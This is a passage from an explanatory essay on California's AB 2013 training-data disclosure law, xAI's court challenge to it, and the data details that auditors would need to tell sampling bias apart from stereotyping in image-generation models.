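California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to people in the state. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes its central requirement, a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses at least twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the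 data, and why. That comes closest to disclosing the selection rules, but a company can answer that it removed harmful pictures without reporting how many showed women.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the California law as unconstitutional. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected the appeal court's opinion later that year. Even if California wins, neither law requires disclosure of the figures needed to distinguish sampling bias from output stereotyping.

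AI companies have not voluntarily disclosed enough for outsiders to know what their training data contains. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores these companies on how much they publish, found that they had become less open since the year before and were especially secretive about training data.

### What a sufficient disclosure would contain

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* calls on developers to publish the demographic make-up of their training data and where it came from. That would help a great deal, but a single table of percentages for the whole dataset would not be enough to explain a model's engineers. An outsider would need:

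- The share of each trait among the examples that match a particular request, counted with and without captions that name the trait. The two counts can differ widely, as they did for Stable Diffusion's engineers.
- The shares of combinations of traits. In the same study of generated faces, young Black women were 1.3% of the faces across the eight models, compared with an estimated 5.3% of the world's population. FLUX drew 36% women and 9% Black people, but only 2% young Black women.
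- The labelling method and its error rates for each group.
- The places, dates and rules of collection, and the percentage of each group that each filter removed.
- The weight of each kind of example in training, including how often the developer repeated it.
- The same information about the examples used in post-training, and a description of what the developer rewarded.
- The default settings, and any words that software adds to users' requests.

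The first five items concern the data and how the developer selected it. Without the last two, an auditor could compare D with P and with Q, but couldn't tell which later step made Q differ from D.

Developers can't publish the share of every trait someone might ask about, but they could let auditors draw a random sample from the training examples that match a request, with each example's weight attached. If 100 out of 1,000 randomly drawn pictures of engineers showed women, the auditor would know D to within about two percentage points, and could check the same pictures for ages, clothes or backgrounds. Copyright and privacy might rule out publishing the pictures, but auditors could label them on the developer's computers and publish only the counts. The auditor should control the draw, because a developer that picked the pictures would add another unknown sampling process.
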